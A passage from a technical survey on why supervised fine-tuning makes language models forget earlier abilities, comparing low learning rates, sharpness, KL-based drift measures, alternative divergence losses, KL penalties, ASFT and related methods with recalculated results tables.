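where $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps tighten the bound even though the model learns just as much in total. The $k_1$ term remains however small the steps are, so the theorem never promises zero forgetting. It is also only an upper limit, and a tighter limit doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller.

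Their second result is that the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per example to which the model assigns low probability, so a quarter as many of these tokens would allow steps twice as large. This fits one of their experiments, on sorting shopping-search results into four classes. A learning rate of 1e-6 gave the better balance when the demonstrations contained reasoning, but 5e-6 did about as well when they contained only the label.

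The SFT loss has one best distribution for the demonstrated prompts, but it doesn't determine what the model does on other prompts, and many settings of the weights fit the demonstrations equally well. Rofin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has 100 features, some useful for pretraining, some for fine-tuning and some for both. The network fitted the fine-tuning data almost perfectly with either small or large steps, but large steps erased more of the features that only pretraining had needed.

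### The role of sharpness

Whether a step is large depends on the curvature of the loss. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\alpha h$. When $\alpha h$ is 1.9, the weights jump across the minimum to a point 90% as far away on the other side. When $\alpha h$ is above 2, they move further away with each step. Sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction, so a sharp model needs smaller steps.

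Rofin and colleagues tested this by keeping the fine-tuning learning rate fixed and starting from different pretraining checkpoints. Checkpoints from later in pretraining, which were sharper, behaved much as if the learning rate had been higher. They overshot the minimum more often within a step, and their representations rotated faster.

Calculating the exact sharpness of a large model is impractical, so Rofin and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured the KL between the model's predictions with and without it. By the local KL formula, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ gives an average KL of about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,F$ is the sum of the Fisher matrix's diagonal entries. Their sharpness estimate therefore measures the overall size of the Fisher matrix. The same weight change typically causes more drift in a model that scores as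 sharp, so the sharpness explanation is closer to a KL-based one than it first appears.

Sharpness rises when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose once the rate began to fall. Forgetting after SFT increased at the same point. This may be why, in the work on constant pretraining rates, models pretrained without that final reduction did better after SFT.

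Rofin and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. Most of their models have one to three billion parameters, and the link between pretraining learning rate and sharpness is correlational. They also match models on training loss and do not compare how well the models answer new prompts in the style of the demonstrations, so their results don't show how much useful skill a developer would give up by using a lower rate.

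### Choosing settings for retention as well as skill

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) measured that trade-off directly in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one of three tasks for two passes over the data: chemistry questions, choosing software tools and their inputs (ToolUse), or questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a test for American lawyers. They then measured nine kinds of ability the model had before this training, including programming, mathematics, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

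On ToolUse, an SFT run with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch scored 1.03 points below a more aggressive run but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier ability. The ToolUse test has 97 questions, so the difference in score was one question per run on average. Llama 3.1 8B also learned to answer MMLU questions as well by SFT as by GRPO, with essentially no loss elsewhere, when SFT used a lower rate and a smaller batch than in a run that lost much of the model's earlier ability.

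Researchers had attributed such forgetting to SFT being off-policy. To test this, Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that also learns from demonstrations. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer to the prompt and learns to match a teacher's predictions at each token of that answer. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is also given the demonstration.

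The table gives each method's changes, in percentage points, at the settings with the highest sum of new skill and average earlier ability.

| Task | SFT, new skill | SFT, earlier ability | SDFT, new skill | SDFT, earlier ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +34.6 | −1.4 | +37.0 | −3.2 |
| ToolUse | +28.5 | −2.7 | +28.5 | −2.1 |
| Bar examination | +23.3 | −9.9 | +26.7 | −5.4 |

SFT is competitive on chemistry and ToolUse but clearly worse on the legal questions. When Joshi and colleagues allowed earlier abilities to drop by at most three points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on the bar examination, while SDFT gained 18.5. No learning rate they tried let SFT both learn the legal task well and keep its earlier abilities, so a low rate did not provide all the benefits of on-policy training.

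SDFT was also less sensitive to its settings, though it still needed tuning. Choosing settings by new skill alone raised SFT's chemistry score by another 2.2 points but lowered its earlier ability by 7.1. For SDFT on the bar examination, the same choice raised the score by 0.1 points and lowered earlier ability by 3.1. Better tuning does not fully explain SDFT's advantage on the legal task, although SDFT had twice as many candidate runs to choose from because its teacher has an extra setting.

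### Evidence against a simple distance account

Joshi and colleagues looked for a way to detect forgetting during training without testing earlier abilities. They tracked how far the weights had moved, using the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance and the largest single change. Neither these measures nor the training loss distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others.

This counts against the idea that a low rate works by keeping the weights close to where they started. It counts less against an explanation based on KL, because equal weight changes can produce very different amounts of drift. Suppose the Fisher matrix has an entry of 100 for one weight and 1 for another. Changing either weight by 0.1 gives the same distance by all three measures, but the KL is 0.5 for the first weight and 0.005 for the second.

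Halving the batch size doubles the number of steps in a pass over the data, so under Adam it also doubles how far the weights could move. If forgetting depended on total movement, the extra steps should have increased it. But below the learning rate at which forgetting became severe, smaller batches didn't seem to increase forgetting, and they matched or improved performance on the new skill. This favours an explanation based on the size of each step, though smaller batches also make the gradients noisier, which may have its own effects.

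However, a third pass at a low learning rate improved the new skill slightly but did not bring it to the level that higher rates reached in two passes. Severe forgetting began early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it.

Most of the damage appeared in tasks where the model had to write an answer, such as programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be a change in how the model writes. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing this with multiple-choice versions of the same tasks.

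Without a warning sign, a developer has to test earlier abilities directly, but doesn't have to test all of them. On every task, three tests (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine. A search that lowered the learning rate whenever the model lost more than two points of earlier ability needed four SFT runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and ToolUse, and came within 2.72 points of the best combined score on the bar examination.

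### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make the strongest case that distance from the base model matters, provided it is measured by behaviour. They trained dozens of models by SFT and by GRPO without a KL penalty, using many settings for each method. Forgetting tracked the KL from the base model to the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task, but did not consistently track the size of the weight change.

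The relationship between forgetting and KL could be studied most closely in a small image network that had to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. A single curve relating forgetting to KL explained 96% of the variance and fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning. For language models, a similar fit explained 71%.

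KL and forgetting could be correlated because large updates raise both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore constructed labels that keep the network as close to its starting point as possible while being perfectly accurate. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Much of the difference between the two methods therefore came from the demonstrations rather than from SFT itself.

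Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the network gives 40% to "2", 10% to "4" and 50% to odd digits. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the ratio between the two even answers, giving 80% to "2" and 20% to "4". Its KL to the starting policy is $\ln 2=0.693$. If the answer in every demonstration is "4", SFT approaches a policy that is just as accurate but has a KL of $\ln 10=2.303$. A small learning rate slows SFT's approach to that policy, whereas better demonstrations would change which policy it approaches.

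This could reconcile the results with those of Joshi and colleagues. Their SFT runs with a low learning rate may have kept earlier abilities because their KL was small, even though their weight changes were not unusual. Joshi and colleagues did not report the KL, so this is a guess.

### The same drift in different directions

KL does not determine forgetting by itself. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, fix a drift budget $\delta$ in advance and ask how much a model can learn within it. With $g$ for the gradient of the new task's loss, the problem near the reference model is

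$$\min_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta^\top F\,\Delta\le 2\delta$$

The best change is proportional to $-F^{-1}g$. It moves least along the directions where the model's behaviour is most sensitive. For any direction $u$, the task improvement per unit of drift is

$$\eta(u)=\frac{-g^\top u}{\sqrt{u^\top F u}}$$

where the denominator measures drift by the square root of twice the KL. Take two weights with equal gradients and Fisher entries of 100 and 1. Changing both equally, as Adam's first step does, gives about 0.2 times the gradient. Changing the sensitive weight by only a hundredth as much gives about 1.0 times the gradient, five times the improvement for the same KL.

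Yuan and colleagues tried to find better directions by choosing which layers to train. They trained Qwen3-8B to translate between more than 100 languages, then measured translation quality and general ability in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The translation column covers translation from four main languages, and the last two columns give changes in points.

| What they trained | KL | Translation | General ability |
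|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.32 | −5.0 | −37.8 |
| LoRA | 0.11 | −6.3 | −7.7 |
| Bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −10.0 | −3.1 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 8 | 0.12 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 16 | 0.22 | +5.6 | −3.4 |

Three of these models have a KL between 0.10 and 0.12, but one improved at translation without losing general ability while the other two became worse at both. Direction therefore matters a great deal. The size of the KL matters too, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that only direction matters goes too far. When Yuan and colleagues strengthened an explicit KL penalty enough to cut the KL from 0.23 to 0.05, the loss of general ability shrank from 23.6 points to 3.4.

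Yuan and colleagues' results conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues partly because the two groups measure drift differently. Yuan and colleagues define drift on general prompts and estimate it with the original output layer held fixed. Their demonstrations also contained only final answers, although the models had to reason at test time. This mismatch may make the choice of layers unusually important.

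These experiments show that better directions exist, but they vary the layers, not the learning rate. A lower rate shortens the first step without changing its direction, so it can change the overall direction only through later steps, whose gradients are computed at different points. Any benefit from a better direction therefore needs a mechanism like the one Rofin and colleagues describe, in which large steps overshoot along sensitive directions and cause drift that does little to improve task performance.

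### Which explanation fits best

In Rofin and colleagues' experiments, a low learning rate kept its advantage even when models were trained to the same loss. That advantage should have vanished if the low rate helped only by leaving training incomplete. This finding, the batch-size results and the comparison with averaged weights make implicit regularisation the best supported of the three explanations. Most of the evidence comes from small models, however, and only Rofin and colleagues compared models at the same loss.

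The KL may still be part of the mechanism. Small steps could lead to solutions with lower KL, and the lower KL could explain the retention, as Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest. Checking this would require measuring the KL of models trained to the same loss at different learning rates. Rofin and colleagues measured angles, Joshi and colleagues measured weight changes, and Lin and colleagues compared benchmark scores.

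How a developer should use a low learning rate depends on which explanation is right. If only total distance matters, every extra step adds to it, so training should stop early. If the size of each step matters more, the developer can take more small steps with little extra forgetting, as Joshi and colleagues did with smaller batches. This has limits, because forgetting still built up over eight domains in *GAIN*, and on the bar examination even the best SFT settings reduced earlier ability by almost ten points.

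## Whether other divergences or an explicit penalty do better

Lowering the learning rate doesn't change the SFT loss, so the reference model still has no effect on where the minimum lies. A different loss could give it one. Wang and colleagues start from an objective that combines an f-divergence, which measures how well the model fits the demonstrations, with a KL penalty, which limits its drift from the reference model. They keep the penalty and change the f-divergence. Other researchers fit the demonstrations by likelihood and add an explicit penalty on drift. In preference training, some have replaced the KL penalty with another divergence.

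### The Pearson and squared Hellinger losses

With $\beta=1$, the general formula of Wang and colleagues maximises the following expression, averaged over the demonstrations:

$$-f^*(-r)-V(s_0),\qquad r=u+V(s_0)-V(s_T),\qquad u=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the value terms are zero, then $r=u$, and inserting the conjugates gives $u$ for total variation, $u-\tfrac14u^2$ for Pearson chi-squared and $\frac{u}{1+u}$ for squared Hellinger. The derivative of each expression with respect to $u$ is the weight of a demonstration in the gradient.

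| Loss | Weight | $u=0$ | $u=1$ | $u=2$ | $u=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson | $1-\tfrac{u}{2}$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Squared Hellinger | $\frac{1}{(1+u)^2}$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

All three losses start out the same, because $u=0$ at the base model. As a demonstration becomes more likely than it was under the base model, SFT keeps pushing its likelihood up just as strongly, while the other two losses push it up less. The Pearson loss is SFT with a penalty on the squared implicit reward, much like the one Wulfmeier and colleagues added.

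When $u$ exceeds 2, the Pearson weight turns negative, and training makes the demonstration less likely. This happens because the formula for the conjugate is used outside the range where it is valid, as with total variation. The correct conjugate is flat there, so the weight should stay at zero.

The Hellinger loss becomes infinite at $u=-1$, where a demonstration's probability has fallen to 37% of its original value. In the two-answer example with a 50/50 base model, the SFT solution gives B an implicit reward of −1.609, which is below −1.

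Long responses reach these values quickly, because $u$ is a sum over tokens. In a 200-token response, $u$ reaches 2 when each token's probability rises by 1%, so Pearson training would stall almost at once. If training raised the average log-probability per token by 0.1, $u$ would be 20, and the weight would be −9 for Pearson and 0.002 for Hellinger.

Multiplying $u$ by 0.01, the $\beta$ that Wang and colleagues use for DPO, would change those weights to 0.9 and 0.69, not far from SFT. So $\beta$, which drops out of SFT, largely determines what these losses do. Wang and colleagues omit $\beta$ from their formulas for the two losses, and they don't report whether they divided $u$ by the response length or applied the losses token by token.

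### The missing value term

The general formula subtracts $V(s_0)$, the value of the prompt. Wang and colleagues' table of losses includes this term for both directions of KL but omits it for Pearson, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon. For total variation, the term cancels. The KL row also appears to contain the difference $\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}}$ where the formula gives $-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, though this may be only a typographical error.

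Without the subtraction, the objective doesn't penalize raising the value of the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating values from the log-sum-exp of the logits, but a network can change that estimate without changing any probability by adding the same constant to every logit. If gradients pass through the estimate, the model could reach the Pearson optimum of $r=2$ by shifting its logits this way, without learning anything. They don't say whether they blocked those gradients.

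Restoring the term changes the Pearson loss considerably. With $V(s_T)=0$ and $V(s_0)$ at its best value, the objective for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_E[u]-\tfrac14\,\mathrm{Var}_E(u)$$

The first term is the SFT objective, and the second penalises differences in $u$ among the demonstrations for that prompt. If a prompt has only one demonstration, as is common in SFT, the variance is zero and the objective is exactly SFT. This happens because, when the data contain one answer, the Pearson distance is infinite for any model that gives some probability to another.

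The table shows where the two-answer model would end up with each loss when $\beta=1$. The loss in the last row is the SFT loss plus a KL penalty from the model to the base model.

| Loss | Base model gives A 50% | Base model gives A 1% |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Pearson, values set to zero | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson, full formula | 82.9% | 66.3% |
| Squared Hellinger, values set to zero | 66.4% | 22.9% |
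| Squared Hellinger, full formula | 65.4% | 11.1% |
| SFT plus KL penalty | 71.3% | 24.9% |

Wang and colleagues are therefore right that these divergences can keep the base model in the training objective. But for a base model that starts far from the demonstrations, the missing term changes the Pearson result from 66.3% to 7.3%.

They did not get usable results from KL or Jensen–Shannon, whose losses involve logarithms and exponentials. Clipping small values prevented undefined results, but the loss still rose as high as 60 million. With the value terms at zero, the KL loss is $e^{-u-1}$, which reaches 60 million at $u=-18.9$. A 200-token response reaches that $u$ if each token's probability falls by only about 9%.

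One of these KL losses measures fit by the KL from the expert to the model. Its objective is the SFT loss plus a KL penalty, as in the last row of the table. A developer can compute both terms directly, without a conjugate.

### Results after DPO

Wang and colleagues compared the Pearson and Hellinger losses with their low-rate SFT models. Each cell gives the score before and after DPO.

| Model and first-stage loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
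|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 6.3 → 19.4 | 4.3 → 16.2 | 3.3 → 21.1 | 5.9 → 7.0 |
| Llama, Pearson | 5.1 → 20.1 | 3.7 → 17.7 | 3.3 → 24.7 | 5.8 → 7.1 |
| Llama, Hellinger | 4.8 → 19.6 | 3.7 → 17.3 | 17.3 → 19.9 | 5.7 → 6.9 |
| Mistral, SFT | 6.7 → 21.5 | 3.7 → 16.7 | 3.1 → 21.6 | 5.7 → 6.5 |
| Mistral, Pearson | 6.2 → 23.1 | 3.4 → 19.0 | 3.5 → 21.8 | 6.0 → 6.8 |
| Mistral, Hellinger | 6.5 → 23.6 | 3.5 → 20.9 | 3.1 → 22.0 | 5.7 → 6.8 |

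The new losses mostly give slightly weaker models before DPO and slightly better ones after it. The Arena-Hard score of 17.3 for Llama with the Hellinger loss before DPO is almost certainly a mistake. Every other model scored between 3.1 and 3.5 at that stage, and 17.3 is the same model's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate after DPO, which appears one row below in the original table.

The gains are small compared with sampling error. On AlpacaEval 2, the difference between two such win rates again has a standard error of about two points. The length-controlled gains are 0.7 and 0.2 points for Llama and 1.6 and 2.1 for Mistral. The largest raw gain, 4.2 points for Mistral with Hellinger, is a little over two standard errors, but it is the best of several comparisons.

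The results also depend on the judge. The MT-Bench scores above come from GPT-4 Turbo. When GPT-4 was the judge, all four models trained with the new losses scored below their SFT counterparts after DPO, and Mistral with Hellinger fell from 7.0 to 6.0.

Even if the gains are real, they might come from less training rather than a better divergence. The Pearson and Hellinger losses both train less strongly on demonstrations that have already become more likely, which would also explain why the models were weaker before DPO. The natural control would be ordinary SFT, stopped once the probability of its demonstrations had risen by the same amount as under these losses. Wang and colleagues don't report that control, or the learning rates for the Pearson and Hellinger runs.

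### Adding a KL penalty to SFT

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* tests the direct approach, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The study computes the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a demonstration. The penalty therefore covers tokens that the demonstration doesn't contain, which the Pearson and Hellinger losses affect only indirectly. But it applies only along the demonstrated text, not to answers the model would write itself.

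The reference models had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics or programming, then measured changes in behaviour such as refusal, truthfulness and agreement with users' mistaken opinions. The table covers 112 comparisons with the reference models. "Shifted" means a statistically clear change by the study's five-point criterion.

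| $\beta$ | Average change, in points | Shifted | Equivalent to reference | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

A strong penalty halved the average change, while a weak one had little effect. Reinforcement learning still preserved behaviour better. The penalty also reversed some improvements, because it pulls the model towards the reference whether or not a change is good.

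The two-answer example suggests why the strength of the penalty matters so much. If the base model gives A a probability of 1%, this loss raises it to 86.2% at $\beta=0.05$, 80.6% at 0.1 and 39.9% at 0.5. The penalty does little harm where the base model roughly agrees with the demonstrations, but a lot where the model has to learn something new.

The study used one training run per setting. It doesn't report the penalised models' mathematics or programming scores, so its results show that the penalty reduces drift, but not how much new skill a developer gives up by using it.

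### Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports task scores for its method, ASFT, which adds a penalty to Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). DFT weights each token's loss by the token's probability. The objection to DFT is that demonstrations that are already likely get more weight and become even more likely, so the model concentrates on fewer of them and drifts from the base model. On medical questions, the KL divergence from the base model rose much further with DFT than with ASFT.

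The ASFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

with $\lambda=0.05$ in the main experiments. This KL averages over the base model's predictions, so it becomes large if the fine-tuned model gives very little probability to a token that the base model considered likely. In the two-answer example with a 50/50 base model, DFT ends with A at 100%, whereas ASFT stops at 97.0%. In the paper's medical tests, this direction also worked better than the opposite one, which averages over the fine-tuned model's predictions.

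The paper's argument rests on a proof that DFT gives a tighter lower bound on expected reward than SFT, but the proof drops constants that differ between the two methods. Without those constants, each bound is an average of log-probabilities, which can't be positive, while expected reward can't be negative. Both bounds therefore hold trivially, and comparing them doesn't show which loss is closer to reinforcement learning.

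The case for ASFT has to come from the experiments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-2-7B on three medical tests and Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics tests, after training on 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The averages are recalculated from the individual test scores because some of the printed averages for DFT don't match those scores.

| Training | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
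|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

Adding the penalty to ordinary SFT removed nearly all of SFT's gain in medicine and made no difference in mathematics. If SFT's main problem were the lack of a KL penalty, adding one should have improved the results. The penalty helped only when combined with DFT's weighting, and it helped most in medicine, where DFT alone had done worse than the untrained model at 10,000 examples. In mathematics, DFT alone gave most of ASFT's advantage over SFT.

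Some of these differences may not be reliable. The average for DFT on 10,000 medical examples is 29.2% in one of the paper's tables and 26.0% in another. The SFT baseline also does very badly on some larger models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 72.9% to 33.8% after SFT, while ASFT raised it to 78.6%. A drop that large suggests that the SFT settings were unsuitable. With LLaMA-2-7B, though, ASFT beat SFT at every learning rate from 5e-6 to 2e-4, so lowering the rate within that range didn't remove ASFT's advantage.

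ASFT also gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning. On the medical tests, a model trained only with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, averaged 42.3%. Training with ASFT first raised the average to 44.1%, while training with ordinary SFT first lowered it to 40.2%.

The main drawback is memory use, because training has to keep a frozen copy of the base model. For LLaMA-2-7B, ASFT needed 88 GB where SFT needed 39 GB, and took 24% longer. LoRA reduced the memory to 41 GB, because switching off its added weights recovers the base model without a separate copy, but accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.5%.

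### Anchoring a 744-billion-parameter model

The company Writer also used ASFT at a much larger scale, to fine-tune GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, to carry out long tasks using software tools (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026, *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*). Writer trained the model for one pass over the data, with a learning rate of 5e-7 and an anchor weight of $K=0.1$.

Their anchor differs from the one in the original ASFT loss. Instead of comparing predictions over the whole vocabulary, it looks only at each target token. If $p$ is the token's current probability and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the base model, the penalty is

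$$K\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p}-1-\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p}\right)$$

The average of this expression over tokens sampled from the current model is a KL divergence. Here the tokens come from a fixed dataset, so the average is not a KL divergence in either direction.

In the gradient, the anchor pushes the token's log-probability down with weight $K(1-p_{\text{ref}}/p)$, while DFT pushes it up with weight $p$. If a token starts at 1%, the two cancel when its probability reaches about 1.13%, and it stops rising there. If it starts above 2.5%, they never cancel. Considering each token separately, this anchor therefore stops only the tokens that are least likely under the base model.

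Du and colleagues hoped the anchor would also preserve the base model's refusals. On FORTRESS, a test of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model scored 55.4 for safety without a system message, compared with 58.4 for GLM-5.2. It scored 97.4 for answering harmless requests, compared with 97.2 for GLM-5.2.

The model changed little, but the anchor may not be the reason. A low learning rate, a single pass and a small dataset would all limit drift. One of the alternative datasets had about 608 examples, or only 38 steps at a batch size of 16. The team also generated training answers meant to resemble the model's own. They compared SFT with ASFT, and two anchor strengths, in twelve development runs, but published no scores from them.

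### Moving anchors

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue against a fixed penalty in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*. They say that as the model learns, the penalty keeps pulling it back to a base model that no longer suits the task, and that the penalty's gradient conflicts with the gradient from the demonstrations.

Their method, Anchored Learning, first trains an ordinary SFT model and freezes it. A second copy then starts from the base model and learns in rounds. In each round, the training target is a mixture of the copy's current predictions and those of the frozen SFT model:

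$$q^{(t)}=(1-\alpha)\,p^{(t)}+\alpha\,p_{\text{SFT}}$$

They prove that $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{current model})$ is at most $\alpha$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\text{SFT model} \,\|\, \text{current model})$, which limits the size of the step in each round.

The total movement has no such limit, because a model that matches every target exactly converges to the SFT model. After five rounds with $\alpha=0.5$, the base model makes up only 1/32 of the mixture. In the two-answer example, the model would go from 50% to 88.75%, almost as far as SFT. If the method preserves earlier ability, it must be because of the path the model takes or because the model doesn't match the targets exactly. In this respect, the method is more like a low learning rate than a KL penalty.

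Wang, Sun and colleagues compared it with SFT at a low learning rate of 1e-6 on synthetic school mathematics problems (iGSM). The scores are percentage accuracies for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | New skill, low-rate SFT | New skill, Anchored Learning | General ability, base | General ability, low-rate SFT | General ability, Anchored Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 95.4 | 95.0 | 45.2 | 37.4 | 39.5 |
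| 3B | 93.0 | 93.6 | 57.1 | 49.6 | 53.3 |
| 7B | 97.0 | 96.8 | 67.4 | 59.2 | 61.6 |

Anchored Learning kept two to four points more general ability than a strong baseline, with almost equal skill on the trained task. The gain is useful, but each training step takes 1.5 to 2 times as long, and the method needs a finished SFT model first.

They also found that SFT with a fixed KL penalty usually gave a worse balance between new skill and general ability, but they tested only one strength, $\lambda=0.2$. The penalty's effect depends heavily on its strength, so this comparison doesn't rule out a well-tuned fixed penalty.

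### Keeping answers varied without a reference model

Besides controlling drift, a new loss might counter SFT's tendency to make a model's answers less varied. Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), which Ziniu Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this tendency by changing the measure of fit. Wang and colleagues describe GEM as imitation learning with the reverse KL and an entropy term.

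Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that GEM has a simpler form. Its gradient is the same as that of the ordinary SFT loss applied to a sharpened copy of the model's predictions, in which each probability is raised to the power $1/\beta$ and rescaled, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. (This $\beta$ is a temperature, not the weight of a penalty.)

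Because the sharpened copy has to match the demonstrations, the model's own distribution ends up flatter than theirs. With $\beta=0.7$, the two-answer model would settle at 82.3% for A instead of 90%. GEM's gradient also shrinks sooner. When a target token reaches 90% against a single alternative, the gradient on its logit is 0.04, compared with 0.10 for SFT. But the loss contains no reference model, so the minimum is at 82.3% whether the base model gave A 50% or 1%.

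Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned several models on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlapped (lower means more varied). For short stories by OLMo-2-13B, GEM kept most of SFT's improvement in quality with little loss of variety. The overlap was 12.3 before training, 24.5 after SFT and 13.2 after GEM, and a language model rated the stories' quality 3.7, 4.8 and 4.6 out of 5, respectively.

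Varied answers could help later reinforcement learning, but on mathematics the evidence is mixed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 34.9% of Minerva problems in at least one of several attempts after GEM, compared with 30.9% after SFT. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, it solved 76.2% after GEM and 81.7% after SFT by the same measure, even though its average attempt was slightly more accurate after GEM. Klypa and Cherednichenko did not run reinforcement learning from these models.

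### Other divergences in preference training

In preference training, researchers have changed the distance that limits drift. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the reference model is normally the SFT model. A chi-squared divergence in this position charges the policy for leaving the SFT model. In the Pearson loss of Wang and colleagues, it measures how far the model is from the demonstrations. Evidence that one use works says little about the other.

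Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the best policy for this objective. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\lambda(x)$$

The term $\lambda(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in DPO. Putting the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry model gives f-DPO, which Chaoqi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023. For the usual KL penalty, $f'(u)=\log u+1$, and the result is ordinary DPO.

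This step needs a function $f'$ that is invertible and undefined at zero, so that the best policy gives every answer some probability. Total variation fails because its $f'$ takes only two values. Pure chi-squared fails because its $f'$ is finite at zero, so the best policy may rule out some answers altogether. Adding KL to chi-squared solves the problem:

$$f(u)=u\log u+(u-1)^2,\qquad f'(u)=\log u+2u-1$$

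Huang and colleagues (2025) used a mixture of this kind in chi-squared preference optimisation to address over-optimisation, in which a policy moves into regions with little data and exploits errors in the learned reward. Wu, Shi and colleagues report that the mixture reduced over-optimisation compared with KL alone.

The penalties differ most when an answer becomes much more likely than it was under the reference model. If its probability rises by a factor of $u=100$, the logarithm is only 4.6, but $2u$ is 200. Suppose the reference model gives A 1%, people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and $\beta=0.1$. DPO raises A to almost exactly 100%, while the mixed penalty raises it only to 10.7%. The smaller increase helps if the preference labels are unreliable for such answers, and hurts if A really is the better answer.

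Wu, Shi and colleagues prove the first performance guarantees under a general f-divergence for online preference learning, where the model keeps collecting new comparisons. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the best achievable value of the objective and the value the algorithm achieves. If the true reward is among a finite set of candidates, the total regret of one of their algorithms grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

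The choice of divergence affects the bound through a constant, the largest value of $\frac{1}{u f''(u)}$. This expression is 1 for the usual KL penalty and $\frac{1}{1+2u}$, which is always less than 1, for the mixture with chi-squared. For the reverse KL it is $u$, so the bound weakens as the policy moves away from the reference. But each divergence defines its own objective, and regret is measured against the best policy for that objective. A smaller constant therefore means that the algorithm approaches that policy with less regret, not that the policy is a better language model.
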